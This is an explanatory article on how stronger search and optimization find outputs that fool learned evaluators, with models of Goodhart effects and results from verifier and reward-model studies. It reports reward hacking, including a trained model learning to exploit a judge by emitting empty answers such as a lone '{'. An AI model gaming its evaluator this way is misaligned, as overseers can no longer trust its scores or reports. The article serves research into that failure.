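# How stronger search finds inputs that fool learned evaluators

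## What does it mean for search to fool a learned evaluator?

Many AI systems produce outputs in two stages. One component generates candidates, such as answers to a question, moves in a game or designs for a molecule, and another scores them so that the system can keep the best. Where no exact test of quality exists, developers train the scoring component from examples. Like any trained model, it makes mistakes, so a system that keeps the highest-scoring candidate can keep one whose score is too high. Researchers have studied this problem under several names, including overoptimization, reward hacking and Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

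In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), a language model wrote 100 solutions to each problem in a test set. A second model, the verifier, estimated the probability that each solution was correct, and the system returned the solution with the highest estimate. In one problem, Jeff and Brad divide 100 dollars and Jeff gets four times as much as Brad, so Jeff's share is 80 dollars. The smaller of the paper's two systems returned a solution in which Brad gets 100 dollars and Jeff therefore gets 400. The multiplication is right and the solution reads smoothly, but its first line misreads the problem, which makes Jeff's share larger than the total being divided.

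The 100 solutions are the candidates, and the model that writes them, before any selection, is the base policy. The verifier is an evaluator, a learned component that scores or accepts candidates, and the number it gives is the score. A candidate's true value is how good it is by the standard the evaluator's designers had in mind, which here is whether the solution is correct. The 400-dollar solution is a false positive, a bad candidate with a high score. An adversarial input is one that the evaluator badly misjudges and that selection or optimization against the evaluator tends to find. Cobbe and colleagues used "adversarial" for solutions that a larger sample might turn up. Nothing in their system was trying to deceive the verifier, so "fooling" is a figure of speech here.

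The same arrangement now runs on much harder problems. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that scored 30 out of 42 points at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, one point above the gold-medal cutoff. For each problem, it wrote 384 proofs in the first round, collected 16 model judgments on each, and accepted a proof only if all 16 gave full marks. On 30 practice problems, it accepted 25 proofs. A jury of three other models gave full marks to 23 of these and zero to one. A counterexample shows that the optimum claimed in that proof is wrong, yet the proof had received full marks in all 16 original judgments and in eight more by a third version of the model. At the olympiad, both the system's verifier and the jury credited proofs for two problems on which the official graders gave one point out of seven.

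Developers accept this risk because the possible gain is large. Terminal-Bench V2 is a set of command-line tasks for AI agents. According to *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), a perfect selector choosing among all the attempts on the benchmark's leaderboard would solve 98.9% of the tasks. Models often produce at least one correct attempt, and the difficulty is recognizing it.

### Kinds of evaluator

A reward model predicts which of two responses people would prefer. It is trained on pairs of responses that people have chosen between, and training pushes the score of the preferred response above that of the other. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that this constrains only the differences between scores, so a score of 3 has no meaning by itself.

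A verifier judges whether a solution is correct. An outcome verifier scores the whole solution, and a process verifier scores each step. Outcome labels are easy to produce because they only require comparing final answers, but some are wrong. Cobbe and colleagues note that some solutions reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, and the verifier learns to give high scores to those too.

A value function predicts the eventual result from an unfinished state. In a board game, it estimates the chance of winning from the current position, and in mathematics, the chance that the model will reach the right answer from a partial solution. A step-level evaluator can either make this kind of prediction or judge whether the step itself is correct. The two can disagree, since a true statement that doesn't help solve the problem is a correct step but has a low value.

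A judge is a general language model instructed to grade an output, often after writing a critique. A classifier assigns an input to a category such as "dog" or "spam", and its score is the probability it gives to that category. Unit tests and comparison with a known answer also evaluate outputs, but people write their rules by hand, so they are not learned evaluators.

### Kinds of search

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they reason about, counts an algorithm as search if it does significant computation to find an object that scores highly on some objective. Here the objective is an evaluator's score, and five families of procedure cover most cases.

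Best-of-n is the simplest search method. It draws n complete candidates independently from the base policy and returns the one with the highest score. The arithmetic example uses best-of-100.

Beam search uses the evaluator to score solutions while they are still being written. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested a version of it on mathematics problems. In this version, the model might write 16 possible first steps. The evaluator scores them, the search keeps the best four, and the model writes four continuations of each, making 16 again. This repeats until the solutions are complete. The system then adds up the scores of all solutions that share a final answer and returns the answer with the largest total. In a variant called lookahead search, the model writes up to k further steps before the evaluator scores the current one, which is meant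 to give a better estimate.

Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind the Go program AlphaGo, grows a tree of possible futures by one position at a time. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, describe the loop:

1. Selection. Starting from the current position, the search moves down the tree, at each level taking the move with the highest sum of two terms. One is the average result so far, Q. The other is a bonus for moves it has rarely tried, c·√(log n(s) / n(s′)), where n(s) counts visits to the position and n(s′) counts visits to the position after the move. The constant c sets how much the search explores.
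2. Evaluation. On reaching a new position, it estimates the result from there. Older programs played random moves to the end of the game, while newer ones ask a value function.
3. Backpropagation. It adds the estimate to the running average of every position on the path.

When the budget runs out, the program plays the move with the best average score. In a two-player game, the sign of the score flips at each level because what is good for one side is bad for the other. Snell and colleagues observe that lookahead search is a special case of this procedure without the random exploration.

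Planning inside a learned model applies the same idea to actions in the world. A robot controller may contain a network that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. The planner proposes many sequences of actions, runs each through the network and adds up the predicted rewards. It carries out the first action of the sequence with the highest total, then plans again. The evaluator is the predictive network together with the reward estimate, so a plan can score well because the network predicts an outcome that the actions would not produce in reality.

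The last family changes an input directly. Gradient methods calculate how a small change to each number in the input (each pixel value in an image, say) would affect the score, shift all the numbers slightly in the direction that raises it, and repeat. Evolutionary methods keep a population of inputs, make random changes, retain the highest scorers, and repeat. Evolutionary methods need only the scores, whereas gradient methods need access to the evaluator's internals. Neither requires a base policy, and both can find inputs that no ordinary generator would produce.

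### Measuring search strength

Search strength is how hard a procedure selects. The obvious measure is a count of samples for best-of-n, nodes for tree search or steps for gradient methods. For best-of-n there is also a measure of the effect on the output, the KL divergence. It compares the distribution of outputs after selection with the base policy's: take the outputs that selection returns, ask how many times likelier each has become, and average the logarithm of that ratio. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The usual formula is

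KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

and its derivation is short. Rank everything the base policy could write by score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and assume that there are no ties and that each single output is very unlikely. One sample is equally likely to land anywhere on this scale. The best of n samples lands below a point u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so selection multiplies the likelihood of an output at u by n·uⁿ⁻¹. The average logarithm of that factor is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u, and the average of log u for the winning sample is −1/n.

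For n = 10 the formula gives about 1.4 nats, for n = 1,000 about 5.9 and for n = 60,000 about 10. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used samples as large as 60,000 to test their predictions of how true value changes with KL. Increasing n sixtyfold, from 1,000 to 60,000, adds only about four nats.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound on the KL, though much of the literature treats it as exact. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. Selection can at most double the likelihood of the better output, however many samples one draws, so the true KL never exceeds log 2 (about 0.69 nats), while the formula grows without limit. The bound is close when the same output is unlikely to appear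 twice among the n samples, which is a fair assumption for long proofs but not for one-word answers.

KL divergence is useful for measuring optimization within one method, but it is a poor way to compare methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, which retrains the generator, used far more KL than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimization. The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted true value against the evaluator's score instead of KL. A policy can drift in ways unrelated to the score, such as in its choice of synonyms, which adds KL without selecting for anything. A small, well-aimed change can also alter behavior greatly while adding little KL. A gradient search that produces a single altered image may have no distribution of outputs to measure.

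Computation doesn't fully measure a search's strength either. Snell and colleagues compared their methods by the number of answers sampled, counting lookahead search as N × (k + 1) samples for N beams and k extra steps. This is a fair measure of computation, but two searches that use the same amount can raise the score by different amounts.

### Accidents and attacks

In the examples so far, search fooled the evaluator without anyone intending it to. The same happens in image generation, where *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (2025) describes "verifier hacking", in which the search overfits to the biases of whichever evaluator guides it. An evaluator of beauty may give a high score to an attractive image that leaves out details from the prompt, and one that measures the match between text and image may give a high score to an ugly image that includes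 them all.

By contrast, a spammer who rewrites a message until the filter lets it through chooses that input because the filter is wrong about it. *Embedded Agency* makes this distinction using two terms from David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's taxonomy of Goodhart's law: extremal Goodhart, in which optimization moves into a region where score and true value are no longer correlated, and adversarial Goodhart, in which an agent deliberately manipulates the score.

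How good an evaluator needs to be depends on whether it faces accidents or an opponent. With accidents, what matters is how often the base policy produces something the evaluator misjudges, but an opponent can look for a single failure and use it every time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) therefore accepts a model as a checker only if there is an upper limit on its chance of passing a false claim, for every strategy the other side might use. The paper also notes that developers usually report average performance, which can hide systematic failures.

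The distinction between a search and an adversary is not always sharp. *Embedded Agency* argues that a large and rich enough search space is bound to contain candidates that themselves act adversarially, so a search could select an adversary even if nobody intended to include one. This seems right when the candidates are programs or agents, but it hardly applies when they are lists of numbers. Gao and colleagues thought in 2022 that their models were too weak to manipulate an evaluator in this way, and warned that their results might not hold for models that could.

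Accidents and attacks both end at inputs unlike those anyone tested the evaluator on. A developer normally measures accuracy on typical outputs, and the top scorer among a thousand is not typical. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) report that one of their judges was about 98% accurate on a model's ordinary answers to mathematics problems, yet accepted a lone "{" as correct on 63% of problems. The difference between test and use can also be mundane. Snell and colleagues used a step-level evaluator trained on data from GPT-4 to score solutions from a PaLM 2 model, and even best-of-n exploited it easily. They suspected that the two models wrote differently.

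### Search and reinforcement learning

Search leaves the base policy's weights unchanged, so answering one question does not change its output probabilities for the next. Reinforcement learning uses the evaluator's score to update the weights, which makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the evaluator rewards a mistake during training, the policy can therefore learn to make that mistake more often.

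Lyu and colleagues trained a small language model with a judge as its only source of reward and watched for 14 patterns of empty answer, such as a lone "{". The original model produced them only 19 times in 174,760 responses. At that rate, a best-of-100 search has about a 1% chance of seeing even one. Training from a model without added examples of these patterns led to no exploitation within 300 steps. The researchers then mixed the patterns into the model's earlier training data so that it produced them more often. In 12 of the main runs, the model learned to exploit the judge. Each time, it first exploited the pattern with the highest product of two rates: how often the starting model wrote it and how often the judge accepted it. The judge had rewarded between 234 and 804 responses with that pattern before the exploitation began.

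Best-of-n needs no such accumulation. One false positive with the top score is enough to spoil an answer, though it spoils only that answer.

Real systems combine search with training. Moshkov and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train one of their proof writers, then ran a search with all the weights fixed. Their search also fed the verifier's critiques back into the prompts for the next round, which steers later candidates toward what the verifier accepts. Other developers train a model on the candidates that a search has selected, which Liu and colleagues list separately from both search and reinforcement learning. Any false positives among those candidates then become training data.

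## Why would more search find more of an evaluator's mistakes?

A search that keeps the highest-scoring candidate favors both good candidates and those the evaluator overrates. Drawing more samples brings in more of both. Which kind gets the top score depends on how large the evaluator's errors get and which candidates they fall on. Four simple models of those errors predict four different curves for the true value of the best-of-n winner as n grows.

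### Random noise

Suppose each score S is the true value X plus an error Z, where X and Z are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. If a candidate scores s, how much of that score should we expect to come from its true value?

To find out, look for the number k that makes X − kS uncorrelated with S. The covariance of X and S is Var(X), because Z has nothing to do with X, and the variance of S is Var(X) + Var(Z). This gives

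k = Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

With normal distributions, the remainder X − kS is then independent of the score and averages zero, so a candidate with score s has an expected true value of k·s and an expected error of (1 − k)·s. Gao and colleagues describe this as selection being split between true value and noise in proportion to their variances.

Let X and Z both have a standard deviation of 1, so that k is one half and the score has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The best of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 4.6, with about 2.3 from true value and 2.3 from error. The best of 1,000,000 draws is on average 4.86 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 6.9, with about 3.4 from each.

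The larger search found a larger mistake, since the error in the winning score grew from 2.3 to 3.4, but it also found a better candidate. An evaluator without errors would have picked candidates with true values of 3.2 and 4.9. Noise as large as the signal therefore reduces the gain by about 30% at every n, but the true value never falls as n grows.

The gap between the winner's score and its true value is called the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that when someone estimates the value of several alternatives and picks the one with the highest estimate, that alternative is worth less on average than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. If three options are all worth exactly zero, and each is estimated with an independent normal error of standard deviation 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. With 30 such options it averages 2.0,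 and with 1,000 it averages 3.2. The gap shrinks when the true values lie further apart. This pattern still held after Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, replaced some faulty simulation results.

*Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because one can "just use Bayes". In the Gaussian model, that means multiplying every score by k, which gives an estimate of the winner's true value that is correct on average. But because k is the same for every score, the ranking doesn't change, and the search still returns the same candidate. The correction can change the choice only if some scores are noisier than others.

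In this model, true value would always rise with the score if the evaluator's only errors were independent Gaussian noise. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, true value eventually fell, so they concluded that their evaluators must have had errors of some other kind.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Very large values are extremely rare in a normal distribution but less rare in some others, such as the distribution of financial returns. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked what happens if an evaluator's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error exceeding z shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of z.

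The effect is easiest to see if the search keeps every candidate that scores above some threshold t, where raising t is much like raising n. A candidate with true value x passes if its error Z is larger than t − x, so selection favors good candidates only to the extent that Pr(Z > t − x) is higher for them.

When the threshold is 10, a candidate of true value 2 needs an error of 8 to pass, and a candidate of true value 0 needs an error of 10. If errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, the better candidate is about 80 million times likelier to pass. If errors are heavy-tailed, with Pr(Z > z) = 1/z³ for z above 1, it is only 1.95 times likelier to pass, and at a threshold of 100 the ratio falls to 1.06. At that threshold, two units of true value reduce the error needed by only 2%, and almost everything that passes does so because of one huge error.

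Kwa and colleagues proved that if the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of the candidates above the threshold returns to the base policy's average as the threshold rises without limit. They call this catastrophic Goodhart. In the example, where true values are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, the best of 1,000 candidates has a true value of about 0.4 on average, and the best of 1,000,000 about 0.04. A single sample has an average of zero, so the average true value rises with more search, peaks, and then falls back toward zero. The winning score keeps growing because one candidate in a thousand has an error above 10 and one in a million has an error above 100.

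"Catastrophic" is a strong word for this outcome, because searching loses all its benefit but the winner is never worse on average than a single random draw. When the evaluator's error is independent of true value, a higher true value can only help a candidate win. Search can do worse than no search only if the evaluator's errors favor bad candidates.

Exponential errors are the borderline case. If Pr(Z > z) = e^(−z), one extra unit of true value makes a candidate about 2.7 times as likely to pass, whatever the threshold. Raising the threshold therefore leaves the modest preference for good candidates unchanged, and with the example's normally distributed true values, the gain levels off at one standard deviation. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak version of the law, in which further optimization is useless for the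 true goal, from a strong version, in which it is harmful. The paper proves that the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal determines which version applies.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models for signs of heavy-tailed errors. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with both models, and 16,000 sequences written by the language model Llama 7B-chat with the larger one. The scores on Llama's text looked roughly normally distributed. They then ran an adversarial search for token sequences with high scores. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, and Llama would write it with a probability of about e^(−1340). These results suggest light tails, although scores are only indirect evidence of how errors are distributed, and nobody can search all the possible sequences.

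Kwa and colleagues proved that true value grows without limit as selection gets stricter, provided that true value has no upper bound and the errors are independent of it and have light enough tails, as Gaussian errors do. But this contradicts the declines that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues' preferred explanation is that the errors depend on true value. They also mention that a better search might find heavy tails in the open models, or that OpenAI's reward models might have had them all along.

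A small example of theirs shows how much depends on independence. True values have a standard deviation of 1. The evaluator scores every candidate perfectly, except that those with true values between −1 and 1 get a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. The evaluator is unbiased at every level of true value, and its errors have light tails. Yet about one candidate in a thousand is a mediocre one with a score above 6, while only one in a billion deserves such a score. A strict search therefore returns mediocre candidates almost every time and can't get the average true value past 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as zero. Since passing is easier for candidates near the top of the mediocre band, it should be 1, but the gain stops either way.)

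Kwa and colleagues note that squeezing the scores into a fixed range, which removes heavy tails, prevents the catastrophe in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. It doesn't help with best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores. Squeezing them into the range from 0 to 1 keeps that order, so best-of-n still picks the same candidate.

### Accepting or rejecting

Some evaluators only accept or reject, and the search draws candidates until one passes. Let a be the generator's success rate, meaning the share of its answers that are correct, and let e be the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that the evaluator accepts. Assume that it accepts every correct answer. In one draw, the probability of a correct, accepted answer is a, and the probability of a wrong, accepted answer is (1 − a)e. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is therefore

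(1 − a)e / (a + (1 − a)e)

as Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, write it in their own symbols.

With e = 0.05, 17% of the answers the evaluator accepts are wrong if the generator succeeds 20% of the time, and 83% are wrong if it succeeds 1% of the time. The evaluator is the same in both cases, but the weaker generator produces 99 wrong answers for every correct one, and the evaluator accepts about five of them.

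The number of samples doesn't appear in the formula because each draw is independent. An answer accepted on the 500th attempt at a problem is as likely to be correct as one accepted on the first. More sampling raises the chance that some answer is accepted, so accuracy rises toward a ceiling of 83% for the stronger generator and 17% for the weaker one. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) point out in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that if a strong model's accuracy on one attempt is above a weak model's ceiling, no number of samples from the weak model will match it. The ceiling disappears only if e is zero, as with a formal proof checker.

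Stroebl and colleagues measured such ceilings on programming tasks. Their evaluators were unit tests rather than learned models, but the same arithmetic applies. They took 200 or more samples per task from most of their models, kept the programs that passed the standard tests of the benchmark HumanEval, and ran these on a much larger set of tests. One program that was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list also rounded them down to whole numbers. The standard tests missed this error because they contained only whole numbers. Among programs that passed the standard tests, weaker models had a larger share of such false positives. Even with unlimited sampling, several of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o.

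This model predicts a plateau for a single problem. Over a set of problems of mixed difficulty, though, the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises with the number of attempts. Easy problems drop out early because the evaluator soon accepts a correct answer, so the problems still running after many attempts are mostly those where a is low.

Stroebl and colleagues calculated how often accepted programs are wrong, using values they had measured for Llama 3.1 8B. They counted 58% of tasks as easy, with a success rate of 0.87 per attempt, and 42% as hard, with a success rate of 0.13. The tests accepted a quarter of the wrong programs. Of the programs accepted on the first attempt, 16% are wrong. After one rejection, the chance that the task is hard rises from 42% to 83%, so 42% of the programs accepted on the second attempt are wrong, as are 58% of those accepted on the third. If a wrong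 program does as much harm as a correct one does good, it is best to stop after two attempts, even if computation is free.

In their experiments, when a false positive did four times as much harm as a correct program did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared. When the harm was great enough, it was best to make no attempts. The increase was steep for Llama 3.1 70B and much more gradual for the Code Llama and Command models, and they found no intuitive reason for the difference.

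Rao and colleagues found the same pattern in mathematics. They grouped problems by how many attempts the model needed before the verifier accepted a solution, then asked human experts to check samples of the accepted solutions. The experts rejected 28% when the model needed two attempts, 35% when it needed three or four, and 49% when it needed five to eight. Two language models checked the same groups and, in nearly every case, reported less than half as many false positives as the experts did, so a developer who relies on a model for this check could badly underestimate how often the verifier accepts wrong solutions.

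### Rare inputs that outscore every correct answer

In the accept-or-reject model, a false positive counts the same as a correct answer. The outlook is worse if it scores higher.

Suppose that 20% of a model's answers are correct. A further 0.1% are adversarial inputs, wrong answers that score higher than every correct one. The remaining 79.9% are wrong answers with scores below those of the correct ones. Best-of-n returns a correct answer if the sample contains at least one correct answer and no adversarial input. The probability of drawing no adversarial input is 0.999ⁿ. From this, subtract the probability of drawing only ordinary wrong answers, 0.799ⁿ:

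P(correct) = 0.999ⁿ − 0.799ⁿ

| Samples (n) | Chance of returning a correct answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 10 | 88% |
| 24 | 97% |
| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% |

Accuracy peaks at 24 samples. Beyond about 1,600 samples, the search does worse than returning the first answer. None of the models with independent errors can produce this last result.

This evaluator is excellent by ordinary standards. It scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one 99.9% of the time. A developer who checks its judgment on 500 random answers has a 61% chance of seeing no adversarial input. But a search with 1,000 samples has a 63% chance of including at least one, which is enough for the search to select a wrong answer.

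If a share q of the base policy's outputs are adversarial inputs that fool the evaluator, the probability of drawing none in n samples is (1 − q)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−qn) for small q. A search with ten times as many samples therefore needs these inputs to be ten times rarer to keep the same chance of avoiding them. For example, that chance is about 37% with 1,000 samples at q = 0.1%, and also with 10,000 samples at q = 0.01%. To keep the chance of drawing an adversarial input below 1%, a search with 1,000 samples needs an evaluator with at most one such input per 100,000 outputs, and a search with a million samples needs one with at most one per 100 million.

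In the model, adversarial inputs always beat correct answers. In practice, an input may fool an evaluator on some problems and not on others, as the lone "{" did with the judge that Lyu and colleagues tested. When this happens, q varies between problems, and accuracy over a whole benchmark would fall more gradually than in the table because problems with a high q fail first.

### What a small average error guarantees

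These models assume particular errors. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) asked what can be concluded from the evaluator's mean squared error alone. This error, written ε², is the squared difference between an output's score and its true value, averaged over the base policy's outputs. It is roughly what a developer minimizes when training an evaluator on the model's own outputs.

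They measured the loss from best-of-n as regret, the average true value achieved by some ideal policy minus the average true value achieved by best-of-n. Once n is large enough, and leaving out a constant factor, they proved that

regret ≤ R · C · log(R/ε²) / n + √(n · ε²)

Here R is the largest possible true value, and C is the coverage, which measures how much the ideal policy has to boost outputs that the base policy rarely produces. If the base policy is right 20% of the time, and the ideal policy gives only those correct answers in the same proportions, each correct answer becomes five times as likely and C is 5.

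The first term is the risk of drawing no good candidate. It shrinks as n grows and is larger when good outputs are rare.

The second term is the loss caused by the evaluator's mistakes, and it grows with n. In best-of-n, an output can only win if it is one of the n draws, so selection can make a badly misjudged output up to n times as likely as it is in a single draw. If the evaluator's typical (root-mean-square) error on ordinary outputs is ε, the mean squared error over winners can be as large as n·ε², so their typical error can be as large as √n·ε. For example, if scores run from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.01, the typical error on winners could be 0.1 with 100 samples and 1, the whole range, with 10,000.

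Huang and colleagues showed that this upper bound on the regret is nearly tight in the worst case. For any n, there are evaluators with mean squared error ε² for which best-of-n has a regret close to √(n·ε²), even though the base policy covers the good outputs well. These evaluators make their mistakes on outputs that the base policy rarely produces. For example, an evaluator could be wrong by √(n·ε²) on one output in n and right on all others. Its mean squared error is only ε² because the mistakes are rare, but a search with n samples draws at least one such output 63% of the time.

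Two evaluators with the same average error can therefore lead search to very different results. Suppose one is off by 0.01 on every output, and the other is exactly right except on one output in 10,000, where it gives a worthless answer the top score of 1. Both have a mean squared error of 0.0001. Picking the highest-scoring of 10,000 samples with the first evaluator gives an answer at most 0.02 worse than the best one drawn. With the second, there is a 63% chance that the answer is worthless.

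An evaluator's average accuracy is weak evidence of its accuracy on the outputs it ranks highest. With 1,000 samples, the highest-scoring one comes from the top 0.5% of the base policy's outputs more than 99% of the time. Those outputs make up only 0.5% of a random test set, so an evaluator can misjudge all of them and still do well on the test.

Choosing n well reduces the regret only up to a point. The best n balances the two terms and grows as ε shrinks, and the regret at that n is proportional to ε^(2/3). Huang and colleagues proved that no method limited to sampling and scoring can guarantee a regret better than proportional to ε, and they describe a pessimistic algorithm that achieves this. At ε = 0.001, ε^(2/3) is 0.01, which is ten times ε. A developer may also be unable to find the best n, because it differs from prompt to prompt and depends on an error that nobody has measured for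 that prompt.

Best-of-n does better when the base policy produces each good output not much less often than the ideal policy does. This is the case if answers are either right or wrong, as in the example with a coverage of 5. The first term then shrinks exponentially with n, so a modest n is enough, and the second term is still small at that point. Huang and colleagues suspect that this is why best-of-n often did about as well as their own method in experiments. Even there, the results depended heavily on the evaluator. On GSM8K, a set of elementary-school mathematics problems, they drew 8,192 answers per problem from the model Phi-3-Mini. Compared with a single answer, selecting with the smallest of four reward models lowered accuracy by 5.6%, while selecting with the largest raised it by 13.1%.

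### Types of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts such failures into four types by cause. Its terms are now common in this field, and the models above illustrate two of the types.

In regressional Goodhart, selecting for a measure selects both for the goal and for the difference between the measure and the goal. "Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law" models the measure as the goal plus normal noise, as in the Gaussian model. It describes the effect as the most basic kind and as unavoidable, since any inexact measure diverges from the goal at its highest values. The heavy-tailed model has the same structure with a different kind of noise. The accept-or-reject model shares the structure too, because on a given problem an accepted answer is as likely to be correct after many attempts as after one. Knowing that a failure is regressional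 therefore doesn't tell a developer how serious it is, since more search could bring a steady gain, a plateau or no gain at all.

Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways extremal Goodhart, the breakdown of the correlation between measure and goal under strong optimization, can happen. The measure may be a simplification that was accurate enough over the range people observed, such as a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve. Or the relationship itself may change, as when the wind is stronger than an instrument was designed for and the readings are too low. Their formula for this second case has one relationship between goal and measure below a certain score and another above it. The rare-input model fits this case well, since a higher score means a better answer until the score passes that of the best correct answer.

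Gao and colleagues attributed most of the decline in their experiments to extremal Goodhart. In their example, longer answers are always better in the training data, so a reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, and a strong search will then find answers far longer than any in the data. *Embedded Agency* describes extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart, because behavior changes sharply as a system is scaled up.

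Causal Goodhart requires an intervention, as when a teacher raises a student's grade though the student has learned nothing. A gradient method that edits an image to raise its score intervenes in this sense, but best-of-n only selects among outputs the base policy generated. Gao and colleagues use the term more loosely, to include selection on a feature that merely accompanies quality. For instance, even if informative answers tend to be long, picking long answers may not yield informative ones. They expected the effect of such selection to look like regressional Goodhart in their data.

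Adversarial Goodhart requires an opponent, and none of the four models includes one. Their errors stay fixed as the search grows, whereas an opponent can add new errors where the search will find them.

### Rise, plateau or fall

A single formula covers all four models. It reuses the ranking from 0 to 1 behind the KL formula, now with ties broken at random, and the factor n·uⁿ⁻¹ by which best-of-n boosts an output at rank u. If m(u) is the average true value of the outputs at rank u, the average true value of the winner is

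∫ m(u) · n · uⁿ⁻¹ du, taken from u = 0 to u = 1

As n grows, the factor n·uⁿ⁻¹ shifts nearly all the weight to ranks within a few multiples of 1/n of the top, so the result depends on the shape of m there. If true value keeps increasing with rank up to the top, as it does with Gaussian noise, more search always helps. If m is flat near the top, as it is for an evaluator that only accepts or rejects, the result levels off. If m drops near the top, the result eventually falls. With heavy-tailed errors, m falls back to the average of the base policy. With rare adversarial inputs, it falls to zero over the last 0.1% of the ranking.

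The size of an evaluator's errors matters less than whether m keeps rising through the top of the ranking. More search keeps helping with a noisy evaluator if its m keeps rising, but eventually makes results worse with a precise evaluator if its m collapses in the top ten-thousandth. A good result at one n also doesn't guarantee a good result at a larger n. If 20% of candidates are correct and one in 10,000 is adversarial, accuracy falls from 99% at 100 samples to 90% at 1,000 and 37% at 10,000. To find out whether 10,000 samples are too many, a developer has to check the true value of candidates from about the top ten-thousandth of the ranking, and finding those takes a search of about 10,000 samples.

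## What happens when a scorer picks among a language model's samples?

In 2021 and 2022, OpenAI researchers drew many samples from models much weaker than today's and checked the ones the scorer picked. As the number of samples grew, the true value of the picked samples first rose and then fell. Results from 2025 and 2026 are more mixed. With current evaluators, average accuracy across many problems often keeps rising, but accuracy on some of those problems falls sharply.

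### A verifier for arithmetic problems

Cobbe and colleagues built the GSM8K problem set for their 2021 study. Each problem takes two to eight steps of simple arithmetic. To train the verifier, they sampled 100 solutions to each training problem from a model with 6 billion parameters and labelled each solution correct or incorrect by its final answer. The verifier also had 6 billion parameters.

With 100 samples per test problem, the verifier's top choice was right slightly more often than a single answer from a fine-tuned model about 30 times as large, with 175 billion parameters. Accuracy rose until about 400 samples, then began to fall. The researchers concluded that beyond this point, the risk of finding a solution that fools the verifier outweighed the benefit of more search.

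They also varied the sizes of the generator and verifier separately. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than the reverse. They suspected that the verifiers often relied on fairly coarse heuristics instead of checking each solution thoroughly. Such heuristics can fail on the unusual solutions in a larger sample.

Taking the most common final answer among the few highest-ranked solutions worked better than returning the top solution. The best number of solutions to include in this vote was three to five with 100 samples and about 30 with 3,200 samples.

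The model of rare adversarial inputs suggests why. Suppose again that 20% of answers are correct and 0.1% are wrong answers that outscore every correct one. A sample of 3,200 answers then contains about three of these wrong answers on average, so the top-ranked answer is correct only 4% of the time. But the top 30 consist of about three wrong answers and 27 correct ones, so the vote almost always picks the correct answer. Voting would fail if the evaluator overrated a common misreading of the problem, because many of the top 30 would then share the same wrong answer.

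### A reward model in place of people

Open-ended answers have no final result to check, and collecting enough human judgments to trace a whole curve is expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had trained on human preferences. They called it the gold model and treated its score as the true value.

A generator with 1.2 billion parameters wrote pairs of responses to a broad range of instructions, and the gold model labelled the better response in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train the evaluators, which were reward models smaller than the gold model, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Best-of-n picked the response that an evaluator scored highest, and the gold model then scored that response.

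Averaged over many prompts, the gold score followed a simple formula:

R = d(α − βd), where d = √KL

R is the gain in gold score over the base policy. The coefficient α sets how fast it grows at first, and β sets how fast further search reduces it. The formula uses d, the square root of KL, because if scores are normally distributed, the highest score among n samples grows roughly in proportion to √(log n), and therefore to d. With independent Gaussian errors, true value would grow the same way and β would be about zero. A positive β therefore measures how far the evaluator departs from that case.

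The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the maximum gain with this evaluator is α²/(4β), at d = α/(2β). At twice that distance, d = α/β, the gain is back to zero, and beyond that the search does worse than returning a random sample. Since KL is the square of d, the gain disappears at four times the KL of the peak.

Suppose, for illustration, that an evaluator's peak is at 4 nats, or about 150 samples. The formula then gives these gains:

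| Samples (n) | KL (nats) | Share of the maximum gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 83% |
| 150 | 4.0 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 95% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 66% |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 0% |

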